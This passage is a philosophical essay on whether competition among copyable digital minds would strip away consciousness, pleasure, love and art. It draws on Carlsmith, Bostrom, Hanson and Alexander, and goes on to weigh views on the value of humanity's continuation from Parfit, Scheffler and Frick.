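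Biologists have watched replicating molecules shed parts they no longer needed. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to a virus's RNA if the only demand on it was "the Biblical injunction, multiply". The virus infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chain molecule like DNA. The experimenters put some of the RNA in a tube with raw materials and replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, and they repeated this many times. They gradually cut the time in each tube to 5 minutes to favor the RNA that copied fastest.

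In a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for the replicase. In the tube, those genes were useless and slowed copying. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer make infectious virus. By the 74th, it was only 17 per cent of its original length. In a given time, this short version produced 2.6 times as much RNA as the original and, because each molecule was shorter, about 15 times as many molecules.

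Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, expects something similar to happen to people. Human beings can't merge their minds, rewrite their desires or copy their best workers, and traits such as friendship, storytelling and having a separate self evolved within those limits. If technology removes the limits, minds that drop such traits may get ahead, much as cave fish do better without eyes. (Sotala repeats a popular claim that the RNA shrank to 220 units. That was a different molecule, which Mills, Kramer and colleagues (1975), in *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA*, describe as a product of the replicase itself.)

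The comparison is imperfect. The RNA could lose so much because the experimenters supplied the enzyme, the raw materials and clean tubes. A civilisation of digital minds would have to build and repair its own machines and invent new ones, so it would need to keep a great deal of complexity. Which variants survive also depends on the environment. When Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) kept one raw material scarce, a new variant appeared after ten transfers. So we should expect competition to remove whatever doesn't help enough to justify the resources it uses, rather than strip minds down to almost nothing. It's unclear whether joy or friendship would be among the things removed.

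Some seemingly useless traits and activities do give a competitive advantage. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry, so it shows peahens which males are fit. Human dancing and poetry may have evolved partly for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that digital minds would keep such displays. Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Uploads may also have less wasteful ways to prove their quality, just as a bank would rather see an applicant's accounts than their Rolex. And some displays aren't worth having, such as the ceremonies at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth.

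### Races that everyone would rather stop

Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about competition often conflate two problems with different solutions. One is the negative-sum race, which leaves every participant worse off than some alternative they could have had. For example, two countries might build huge arsenals because each fears the other, even though both would rather have small arsenals and keep the money.

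Carlsmith's larger-scale example comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which models the settlement of space. Colonists at one star system use its resources to launch "seeds", small craft that found new colonies, and most seeds are lost on the way. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so whoever lands first gets them. If each colony at the frontier could launch enough seeds for two to survive, some colonists could pull ahead by leaving earlier or flying further, even if only one of their seeds then survived. The frontier therefore speeds up until each colony leaves, on average, one surviving successor, and the enormous growth at each star only makes up for the enormous losses between stars.

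A small example shows why the settlers can't simply decide to relax. Imagine two of them competing for 100 star systems, where racing means burning 20 systems as fuel:

| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | You keep 50 | You keep 20 |
| You race | You reach 80 and keep 60 | You reach 50 and keep 30 |

Each settler does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30 systems each when they could have had 50. Both would agree to go slowly if the agreement could be made binding. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races like this, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to verify. Timing could matter, however, because an agreement is much easier to reach before the ships have left. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the way our descendants treat the frontier depends on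 how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### When a rival's values are the advantage

Carlsmith worries more about cases where one side has no reason to sign an agreement. In these cases, the strategy-stealing assumption fails. This assumption, named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy a rival would use. The name comes from game theory, where "strategy stealing" is a way to prove that the first player in certain games can't be worse off than the second.

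It is plausible that some rivals with different goals would compete equally well. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible both need energy, factories and weapons first. They can behave identically for a billion years and differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. If they start with equal resources, the utilitarian should do about as well as the paperclip maker.

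But Carlsmith lists several ways in which values could affect the race itself:

- An agent with moral constraints may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rival will.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith notes that we have only about a century of evidence that liberal societies compete well, and nobody has tried most of the alternatives.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, whom an enemy can threaten.
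- An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants value can save the cost of keeping their values the same.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- Agents who never stop to reflect may move faster, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

The clearest case is a race for the 100 systems against a locust-like agent, whose only goal is growth. The locust has no reason to accept a treaty to go slowly, because it has no plans for the systems the treaty would save. It will burn all 50 of its own systems if that makes it slightly faster. The other settler can copy this strategy only by burning everything too, which leaves it nothing to live on or enjoy. Refusing to race can be admirable when it might persuade others to stop, but it achieves nothing against a locust. Carlsmith compares refusing in that case to cooperating with a leopard.

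Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the rival is "a little cheat-sy", because it would be astonishing if, out of every possible set of values, none had an advantage over good ones. Good values might also beat many bad ones, and nobody has encountered a full-blown locust. But Carlsmith thinks that anyone who values power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage, so competition could gradually push agents that didn't start as locusts in that direction. For example, a company might expand to serve its customers and slowly come to treat expansion as the goal.

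### Whether good values would really lose

Even real locusts might not get very far if space favours defenders. A settler who could hold a galaxy with a small part of its resources could spend the rest on good lives. Carlsmith has met several people who are confident that space favours defenders, but doesn't share their confidence. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance at about 80 per cent, and estimates that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. People also disagree about whether space would be peaceful. Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, while *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture largely flawed.

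Being able to defend a galaxy doesn't help a settler who arrives second. How often patient settlers would arrive second depends on how much speed the locusts gain from their values. Patient settlers could postpone all enjoyment until the race was over and carry their plans for good lives as a little extra data. If that slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would lose about four days over a journey of 10 billion light-years near the speed of light. But if burning whole galaxies made the locusts 1 per cent faster, they would arrive 100 million years earlier.

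The settlers could burn galaxies too, at least for a while. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end. There is no point in burning the last reachable galaxies. Seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius, so settlers who burned everything in the inner half and nothing beyond it would keep most of what they reached. This is a good reason to doubt that locusts would take nearly everything, but it assumes that the settlers can stick to a plan for billions of years and care enough about distant galaxies to destroy the nearer ones first.

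A different reply is that competition made people kind in the first place. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that groups who cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Affection helps allies stay together, and anger discourages cheating. Intense competition can also coexist with diversity. Plankton compete fiercely in fairly uniform water and are still hugely diverse, partly because once one type becomes common, selection favors types that can beat it.

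According to Millidge, cooperation benefits agents when they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. It turns into moral rules partly because nobody has time to calculate whether each theft would benefit them. Powerful AIs might have time. They might also read one another's minds, or merge, and then have little use for trust. Machines could cooperate well with one another and still have no reason to include us, just as human cooperation on an enormous scale has done very little for chickens.

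Which competitor wins may also depend on the opponent and the environment, so there may be no single ranking with locusts at the top. Carlsmith observes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and a gorilla beats a shark on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no single winner for everyone to turn into. Bostrom thinks that eudaemonic agents could also survive a war against more efficient rivals by joining the winning side early, especially if advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance. These possibilities leave more room for good values than the locust story suggests, but they don't guarantee that good values survive, because every competitor in such a cycle could be a joyless machine.

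Bostrom claims only that competition's past record gives us no reason to be confident that it will preserve what we value. He is right about that, and the copying argument supports a firmer conclusion. If minds can copy themselves freely and nobody limits it, average income will eventually fall to subsistence. Whether joy or love would then disappear depends on how much they add to the cost of running a mind. If any mind clever enough to run an economy is bound to be conscious, a rival can't save money by leaving consciousness out. But if consciousness is optional and uses 5 per cent of a mind's electricity, a population living at subsistence probably won't keep it.

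## What a world run for efficiency would contain

Minds that can barely pay for their electricity might give up many things besides consciousness. Bostrom describes two worlds that could result, though he predicts neither. In "Mindless Outsourcers", nobody feels anything. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may be conscious, but they only work.

### From hired arithmetic to an empty society

Mindless Outsourcers describes a world where engineers can isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can stop running its own arithmetic module and rent a better one for a few minutes. Next, it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an executive module, which scans its goals and makes its personal decisions for it.

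An upload saves money each time it hires a specialist module for a mental task. One that does its own arithmetic gets worse results at a higher cost, so rivals that hire specialists can undercut it. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Eventually, modules that hire other modules may replace all human-like minds.

Bostrom then asks whether we would care about anything in this society. Some of its members would be very simple, like a single module. We don't think it's wrong to erase a piece of computer code, or that a surgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased bit of brain so that the rest works better. Other members would be vast colonies of modules, like a multinational company. We usually assume that a company feels nothing beyond what its employees feel, and we don't feel guilty about closing one that benefits nobody. Still others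 would be about as complex as a human brain but organised quite differently, and he thinks most of us would value those only if we thought they could have conscious experiences. So a society could contain structures far smarter than anything alive today and still, in a sense, be "uninhabited".

For Bostrom, this is a catastrophe because nobody is conscious. The replacement of humans by machines is not what makes the world worthless.

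The scenario is vague about when consciousness disappears. An upload that rents its arithmetic is presumably still conscious, like a person using a calculator. Consciousness might end when the executive module takes over, or it might pass to whatever coordinates the modules. It's also unclear whether outsourcing would go that far. A maths module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and then the cheapest package could be about the size of a human mind. Companies employ permanent staff for a similar reason, because buying each task separately would be a nuisance. Bostrom replies that human minds may be the best arrangement only for neurons. Software can copy modules at will and send huge amounts of information between them, so its best arrangement may be nothing like a human mind.

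Companies could reach a similar result without anyone taking a mind apart. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of uploads, or "ems", who still fall in love and have friends. In *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks competition would carry such a society much further. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its boss wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. Then robots replace the workers, algorithms replace the inventor and the boss, and banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other factories. Profits may rise at every stage, but by the end nobody benefits from the company.

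Alexander calls an economy made up of such companies the "Ascended Economy". It could open mines, build robots and conquer planets, all to open more mines. It is hard to say how likely this is. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* observes that economists are busy with the economy we have and lack good tools for analysing one like this.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds are still conscious but have lost most of what people enjoy, including humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, food, friendship, parenting and sport. Humans evolved to want these things because wanting them helped our ancestors survive and have children. In a different environment, the fittest minds might be the ones that do drab, repetitive work without a break, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. These minds are the toiling successors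 among the five test futures, and Bostrom thinks their world would be radically impoverished even though they would be conscious.

Competition would preserve the things we value that help a competitor, or that come with something helpful at no extra cost, and would tend to cut the rest.

### Whether consciousness is worth its cost

In his talk, Carlsmith compares consciousness to the holidays that a very demanding employer takes away. The comparison holds only if minds can do the same work without being conscious.

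Perhaps competitors can't do without consciousness. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 interview, Carlsmith points out that anyone competing for whole galaxies has to build very good spaceships, and so has to be extremely intelligent. Such an agent would need a detailed model of the world that included itself, and would need to keep track of its own internal states. If that kind of self-modelling is what makes a mind conscious, a rival can't become more efficient by leaving consciousness out.

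Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that AIs would be conscious. If people who didn't understand flight built a machine that looked like a bird, it might have wings that flapped, but it probably wouldn't fly. Engineers who don't understand consciousness could likewise reproduce many of the features that accompany it in humans and miss the one that matters. The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers would be building AIs to solve many of the problems that brains evolved to solve. But consciousness may be only one way of solving those problems, as feathers are only one way of flying, or it may be a side effect that never did anything useful. In either case, "godlike" minds might run the world without being conscious, as Carlsmith says in the Forethought interview.

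Uploads are a slightly different case, because they begin as copies of conscious brains and somebody would have to remove the consciousness. When Caplan criticised Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), a reader suggested that employers would keep the intellect and eliminate the self-awareness. Hanson replied in the comments that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be removed from a brain without breaking the rest. The reader answered that people who could emulate a whole brain would understand it far better than we do, and would have an endless supply of minds to experiment on. Hanson's reply is a good reason to expect the first uploads to be conscious, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of their successors after a thousand years of experiments.

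Even if every self-modelling mind is conscious, an efficient economy may not need many of them. A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested that one superintelligence could release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith answered that intelligence would still be necessary to fight rivals and solve new problems. That is plausible, but the systems that do the planning can be intelligent without all their tools being intelligent too. The self-modelling argument makes it likely that somebody would be conscious in a competitive world, but it is little help in estimating how many.

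### Pleasure, play, beauty, love and variety

Pleasure might survive if it comes with getting what one wants, since agents in a competitive world would still want things. Carlsmith finds this less convincing than the similar argument about consciousness. But pleasure can also be useful for motivating workers. Alexander expects that anyone who could edit uploads would soon learn to control their reward centres, and that an employer could then make a worker love any task. If so, the workers in All-Work-And-No-Fun might be very happy. An employer would have to ration the pleasure, however, because a worker who felt equally blissful whatever it did would have little reason to work.

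Play has a more obvious use. In a passage from his book that Alexander quotes, Hanson says that mental work lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute. Workers therefore need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that a wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss.

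But uploads could get the benefits of a holiday with hardly any holiday, so an efficient economy would need very little leisure. In an example that Alexander bases on the book, one upload spends every day on holiday. Each morning, the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure and starts work refreshed, yet 99.9 per cent of the uploads are working at any given moment.

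Beauty is sometimes a by-product of good design. A gazelle is beautiful partly because it runs well. Carlsmith doubts that good design produces much beauty, since missiles also do their job well and aren't especially beautiful, and factories are only "okay". Hanson expects a city of uploads to have harsh-looking physical objects but spectacular virtual worlds for leisure. Virtual scenery takes few resources to produce, so if someone still has time to look at it, beauty may well outlast pleasures that require more.

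Love can help people work together. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that workers who think only about the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build good relationships, which love and sex help to form and maintain. But he suggests in his book that uploads might suppress their sexual desire, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention. Parental love looks especially vulnerable. An economy that can copy a skilled adult needs very few children, and Hanson lists parenting, along with art and sex, among the inclinations likely to weaken. Affection for anyone who has nothing to offer is similarly vulnerable, because competition may reward kindness to useful allies but, as Carlsmith notes, doesn't give anyone a reason to be nice to the weak.

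A world run for efficiency might still contain variety. Carlsmith thinks a competitive world could be a changing ecosystem full of different strategies, which would at least be more interesting than a universe of identical paperclips. Even a very single-minded agent would need many kinds of machine for its space programme. But minds could vary much less than machines. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 unusually productive people. If a trillion workers were copied from those 1,000, there would be an average of a billion copies of each.

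### Art as an advertisement

Art and games could also survive because they use up time and resources. Competitors want to know who is clever, healthy, rich or loyal, and a display that uses up a lot of resources can prove it, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom considers whether this could preserve "useless" activities such as dancing and joking, which people already did in the Stone Age.

Suppose, for example, that an employer would pay $10 more to a brilliant upload than to an ordinary one, but can't tell them apart. Composing a symphony takes a brilliant upload $4 worth of effort and an ordinary one $12 worth. Only brilliant uploads gain by composing one, so the employer can use symphonies to identify them, and the economy produces music even though no employer wants to listen to it.

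Bostrom doubts that such displays would preserve much of value. His point that uploads don't need to attract mates is fairly weak, because allies and employers also want evidence of quality.

Cheaper forms of proof are a bigger threat to the symphony. If an auditing firm can inspect an upload directly and certify its brilliance for $1, nobody will spend $4 on composing to get the job. A display has to be expensive to fake, even if an honest person can produce it cheaply. Hanson also expects uploads to show off less than we do, partly because they would be poorer and know one another better. But auditors might find some qualities hard to certify. A composer's originality, for example, seems hard to confirm without hearing something the composer has written.

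The displays that survived might not be worth having either. Gang members who fight to look tough are also sending a signal, and Bostrom says future signals could be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

### Hanson's defence of life near subsistence

Hanson agrees that competition would push uploads' wages down towards the cost of running them, but thinks their lives would still be worth living. Once people have scanned about 1,000 workers and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. But a poor upload needn't be hungry, ill, dirty or in pain. It can relax in a virtual palace, and poverty isn't humiliating when almost everyone is poor. Most uploads would be copies of people who are very good at their work and like it. Hanson notes that productive people tend to be happier,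 and concludes that this world would do well on the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

A lot depends on what "near subsistence" means. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50. If an hour's work paid 50 per cent more than an hour's running cost, an upload could cover its costs by working 16 hours a day, leaving eight for sleep and everything else. At 1 per cent, it would have about 14 minutes left. The 12-hour working day Hanson suggests would require hourly pay of about twice the running cost, which is well within his range but far above bare survival.

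One might also distrust the workers' own judgment that their lives are worth living. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that uploads with evolved values would mostly value life even when it was hard or short. That may be true, but evolution would favour minds that wanted to go on living and copying themselves whether or not their lives were good. Their enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence of a good life than the same enthusiasm from people who hadn't been selected for it. It is still some evidence, and it would be presumptuous to tell a trillion people who seem happy that they are wrong about their own lives.

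Caplan raises a more practical objection on Econlib, asking why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they could find: humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson thinks the most productive people usually aren't like that. He expects typical uploads to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable, because productive people today tend to be. That expectation is reasonable for jobs like today's, but less so for jobs where a copy works alone for an hour and then ends.

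Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't use pain. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use it now, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit. Where workers couldn't quit, as under Stalin and the Nazis, their masters used pain freely, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time.

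Hanson also answers that low wages would make slavery barely worth the trouble. If wages were 1 per cent above subsistence, a slave owner would save only that 1 per cent. But this conflicts with the more comfortable version of his future, because the higher wages that would make free uploads' lives more pleasant would also make enslaving them more profitable. If wages were 50 per cent above subsistence, an owner who paid only for hardware and electricity could keep a third of what a free worker would earn.

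Alexander worries most about the editing of minds. Employers could give uploads something like a permanent, improved dose of Adderall, a stimulant that helps people concentrate, without the physical side effects. If employers also controlled the uploads' reward centres, they could produce workers who thought only about their task. He isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious. He also says some values are worth defending even if they are provincial and arbitrary, and even against a world whose inhabitants are content.

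In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing value only in leisure. He points out that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person an upload economy would want to copy more or less as he is. We admire plenty of workaholics today, so it would be odd to find no value in uploads who resemble them. Hanson also argues that our habits and mental abilities evolved because they were useful, and that repurposing them makes more sense than throwing them out.

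This is a good defence of the early uploads, but a commenter on Hanson's reply explains why it might not hold for later ones. If researchers produced an upload that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry, so researchers could make a fortune by finding more to trim. Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances. He expects the era he describes to last only one or two calendar years, although fast uploads would experience millennia in that time. He and Bostrom could therefore both be right, if uploads have good lives at first and Mindless Outsourcers replace them later.

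### When an empty world would be better

Alexander dislikes the Ascended Economy, but he thinks that with some effort one could regard it as morally neutral, because its members would either lack conscious thought or be permanently content. In the Forethought interview, however, Carlsmith suggests that the most efficient political system might exploit workers who suffer. Such a world could be worse than one with nobody in it.

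Suffering might not be efficient. Employers might get better work with pleasure than with pain, or with signals that nobody feels. But if pain and pleasure worked equally well, an employer that cared only about competing would have no reason to prefer pleasure, and if pain were slightly cheaper, it would choose pain. Good employers could refuse to use pain, but they would lose business to the others.

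A world run for efficiency could contain a great deal of suffering even if nobody were cruel. Carlsmith compares the treatment of AIs to that of animals. Most people would never kick a dog, but they buy pork even though they accept that pigs feel pain in slaughterhouses. Similarly, they might become fond of a charming chatbot and ignore huge numbers of systems that manage data out of sight. Carlsmith also expects biological brains to do only a very small fraction of the thinking in a technologically mature civilisation. If even a modest share of the rest involved suffering, the total could exceed all the suffering in human history.

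Unconscious machines can't make up for anyone's misery, because they feel no happiness. If 99 per cent of the successors felt nothing and 1 per cent were in agony, the world would be worse than if all of them felt nothing.

Hanson expects uploads usually to have a right to suicide, which would let the most miserable end their suffering. But the right protects an upload only if nobody keeps a backup. An employer with a backup could restore the worker to a moment before it wanted to die, and would have a financial reason to do so as long as the worker's output paid for its electricity.

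## What would be lost if humans disappeared

A world full of suffering workers would be bad whether or not it had replaced us. To see what the loss of humans adds, we can imagine humanity dying out without successors or cruelty. Suppose people live long, comfortable lives, nobody kills anyone, and couples have one child on average. Each generation is then half the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion, the population falls below 8,000 within 20 generations, or about 600 years, and the last person dies of old age about 400 years later.

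Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, through suffering and early deaths. On further-loss views, the loss of whatever would have followed is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humans no longer existed, though most pro-extinctionists condemn any method that involves killing.

The three views disagree most clearly about the last death in a plague that gradually kills everyone. An equivalence theorist thinks the plague gets worse with each death and stops getting worse when nobody is left. A further-loss theorist thinks the last death makes things far worse than the one before it. A pro-extinctionist thinks the last death brings some improvement, because nobody remains to suffer or do harm. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

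### When nobody is harmed

An equivalence theorist will find little wrong with the gentle decline, since nobody in it suffers or dies early. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children, so we have no duty to keep humanity going. An essay by the Center for Reducing Suffering describes a world where everyone strongly prefers not to have children and is no worse off for it. This example removes the violence, frustrated wishes and lack of consent we usually associate with extinction. The essay uses it to question whether creating happy people matters for its own sake.

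Narveson's conclusion rests on the person-affecting view that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born can't miss anything, so their absence isn't worse for them. This view is natural but has some strange consequences.

Suppose a doctor tells a woman that a child she conceives this month will have a painful life that is still worth living, while a child she conceives in three months will be healthy. They would be different children, because they would come from different eggs and sperm. If she doesn't wait, the child she has is no worse off, since that child would otherwise never have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, not waiting is therefore no worse than waiting, which is hard to believe.

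A more modest version of this view is that adding people to the world is neutral. But suppose a couple could have no child, have a fairly happy daughter, or have the same daughter and make her very happy. If adding her is neutral in both cases, and "neutral" means "equally good", then both worlds with the daughter are exactly as good as the world without her. That makes them as good as each other, even though one is better for her. Defenders can avoid this by saying that we can't precisely compare worlds with different numbers of people. They would then have to say the same about the end of humanity, which is a weaker claim than saying that nothing would be lost.

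Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in agony. If future misery is a reason against creating people but future happiness isn't a reason in favour, then there is a reason against creating every new generation and none for it, because some lives are terrible even in good times. Someone who holds an equivalence view and accepts this asymmetry will find it difficult not to become a pro-extinctionist.

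Benatar accepts a similar asymmetry. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never being born therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage. On this view, one pinprick in an otherwise blissful life would make that life not worth starting, and most people will take this as a sign that the argument is mistaken. Other pro-extinctionists point to poverty, abuse and the harm people do to animals and forests. These complaints are serious, but they depend on how people behave, which could improve. The harm to forests is also no reason to welcome displacement if machines would cover the land with solar panels.

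Equivalence theorists would probably find more to object to in real displacement than in the gentle decline. Some couples would want children and be unable to afford them. The last generations might despair if they knew they were the last, and Benatar thinks their lives could be so miserable that it might be justified to create a few more people to soften the end. A few hundred old people would normally have nobody to grow their food or treat their illnesses, but machines that can do every job could look after them, provided the machines still served people. Loneliness would be harder to cure. But these are reasons to make the decline kinder, and an equivalence theorist would have no objection once it was kind enough.

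### The lives nobody would live

Billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference from extinction is that others will survive them. Those who think extinction involves a further loss, beyond the harm to the people who die, have to explain why that difference matters so much.

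In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be so bad because of how long the future could be. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars, but he thought the second difference was much greater. If 1 per cent survived, they could eventually rebuild, and civilisation might continue for a very long time, but if everyone died, there could be no later generations.

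Bostrom's conservative estimate is that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people alive today. According to the total view in population ethics, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being, so losing 10^16 good lives would be immensely bad. On this view, the gentle decline would be almost as bad as a massacre. It allows about 8 billion more people to be born (4 billion, then 2 billion, and so on), which is less than a millionth of 10^16. The absence of killing also improves the outcome, but only by a tiny fraction of the total loss.

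This argument works only if future lives would be good on the whole. In 2011 Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. If they made it terrible, extinction would be better by the same arithmetic. The argument also requires us to reject the person-affecting view, and someone who finds it absurd to mourn 10^16 imaginary people may prefer to keep that view despite its problems.

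The total view also doesn't explain why it matters that humanity lasts. If only the number of happy lives counts, trillions of people who all live at once and then die out are as good as the same number spread over a million years. But *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that people prefer a longer human history with fewer people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people alive at once.

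Parfit also described people who care little about the sum of happiness and more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the greatest achievements would probably have come in later centuries. They could regret the gentle decline less than a sudden end, since a shrinking population would still have several centuries to write its best music.

### Projects that need later generations

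Few people who learned that the Earth was going to be destroyed would start by adding up the happiness and misery its destruction would prevent. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) offers a different account of why the end of humanity would dismay us. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. Much of our horror would be for the people we love, who would die early. To set that aside, he uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody needs to die early there, yet Scheffler thinks such a world would be full of apathy and despair. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue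 them and stop caring about them.

If humans were about to disappear, cancer research would most clearly lose much of its point, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in helping patients over a long period. Writers and composers might lose heart without a future audience. People who maintain a religious or national tradition would know that it was about to end. Scheffler suspects that even reading novels, eating good food and having sex might become less rewarding, though he is less sure about these.

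Scheffler argues that we are less selfish than we might think, because in one respect the arrival of strangers who don't exist yet matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and we don't treat this as a crisis. We carry on with cancer research knowing that we may not live to see the cure. But if nobody came after us, many of us would lose interest in the work.

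Scheffler thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. If he is right, disappointment at humanity's unexpected end doesn't fully explain how people in the infertile world feel. He admits that all such predictions are speculative, and the last generation might adapt better than he expects. They could take up projects that don't depend on posterity, such as caring for one another, and have lives as good as ours while still regretting that nobody would follow them.

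The conjecture is less convincing in the gentle decline, at least for a long time. When each generation is half the size of the last, the number of people still to be born is always about equal to the number alive. A cancer researcher 300 years into the decline would have nearly 8 million contemporaries and about as many future people to help. Scheffler accepts that humanity will end eventually. Knowing this doesn't stop us working now, so a distant end may not stop people then. The despair he describes would mostly affect the last few generations, who would number in the hundreds or fewer.

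Much of Scheffler's argument is therefore about harm to living people, which an equivalence theorist can also count. But he thinks the continuation of human life also matters to us in its own right. In his account, valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Someone who loves jazz would be sorry to learn that nobody would play it after next year, even if they were going to die next week. Scheffler points out that such attitudes involve no false belief or mistake in reasoning, so it isn't clear what would make them irrational, though he doesn't claim to prove that they are correct.

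### Humanity as something to preserve

The philosopher Johann Frick objects to extinction on similar grounds. As Finneron-Burns explains, Frick holds that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to our capacity for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. We can respond to this value by cherishing and protecting humanity, which doesn't commit us to making as many people as possible. Frick can therefore regret extinction without claiming that childless couples deprive the world of something.

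Finneron-Burns replies that the comparison with a treasured object is harder to apply to people, because people die. We can preserve the Great Sphinx without building another one, but preserving a forest requires planting new trees. If Frick values individual humans, respecting their value gives no reason to replace them when they die. If he values humanity as a whole, he has a reason to want new people, but he needs to explain how many are enough.

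On Frick's view, the point at which the gentle decline becomes bad depends on how many people are enough to sustain humanity's final value. A fall from 8 billion people to 8 million might take none of that value away, since 8 million people can keep up universities and orchestras. The decline would be a disaster only if it continued to extinction. On the total view, it becomes bad much earlier. If the population stayed at 8 million for ever, and each life was as good as before, 99.9 per cent of the future's well-being would be missing. A total utilitarian might therefore regard a small, permanent human population as almost as bad as extinction, while Frick might be content with it.

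Mogensen groups Frick with the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended the conservative view that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, in addition to our reason to want the world to contain as much value as possible. A person might refuse to destroy a good painting even if its canvas could be used for a slightly better one. This view explains why human extinction could be a loss even if it wouldn't have been a loss had humans never evolved.

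This is the most natural objection to the gentle decline, because it doesn't depend on anybody suffering or on 10^16 future lives. But it is hard to say how much it should count. Languages, cities and religions have value too, and people sometimes let them go for good reasons. If the last few thousand people didn't want children, it would be odd to insist that they have some for humanity's sake. They might share the regret and still decide it didn't outweigh their own wishes.

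Frick also wants humanity to flourish and sees no point in a humanity that "grimly soldiers on". His view therefore does not imply that we have reason to prolong humanity regardless of its condition, and it raises the question of what has to continue for humanity to survive.

### What "humanity" refers to

The simplest definition of humanity is all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns tests this definition with three cases in which members of the species remain. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, a disease takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. She thinks humanity would have ended in all three, because the things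 that made it valuable would be gone.

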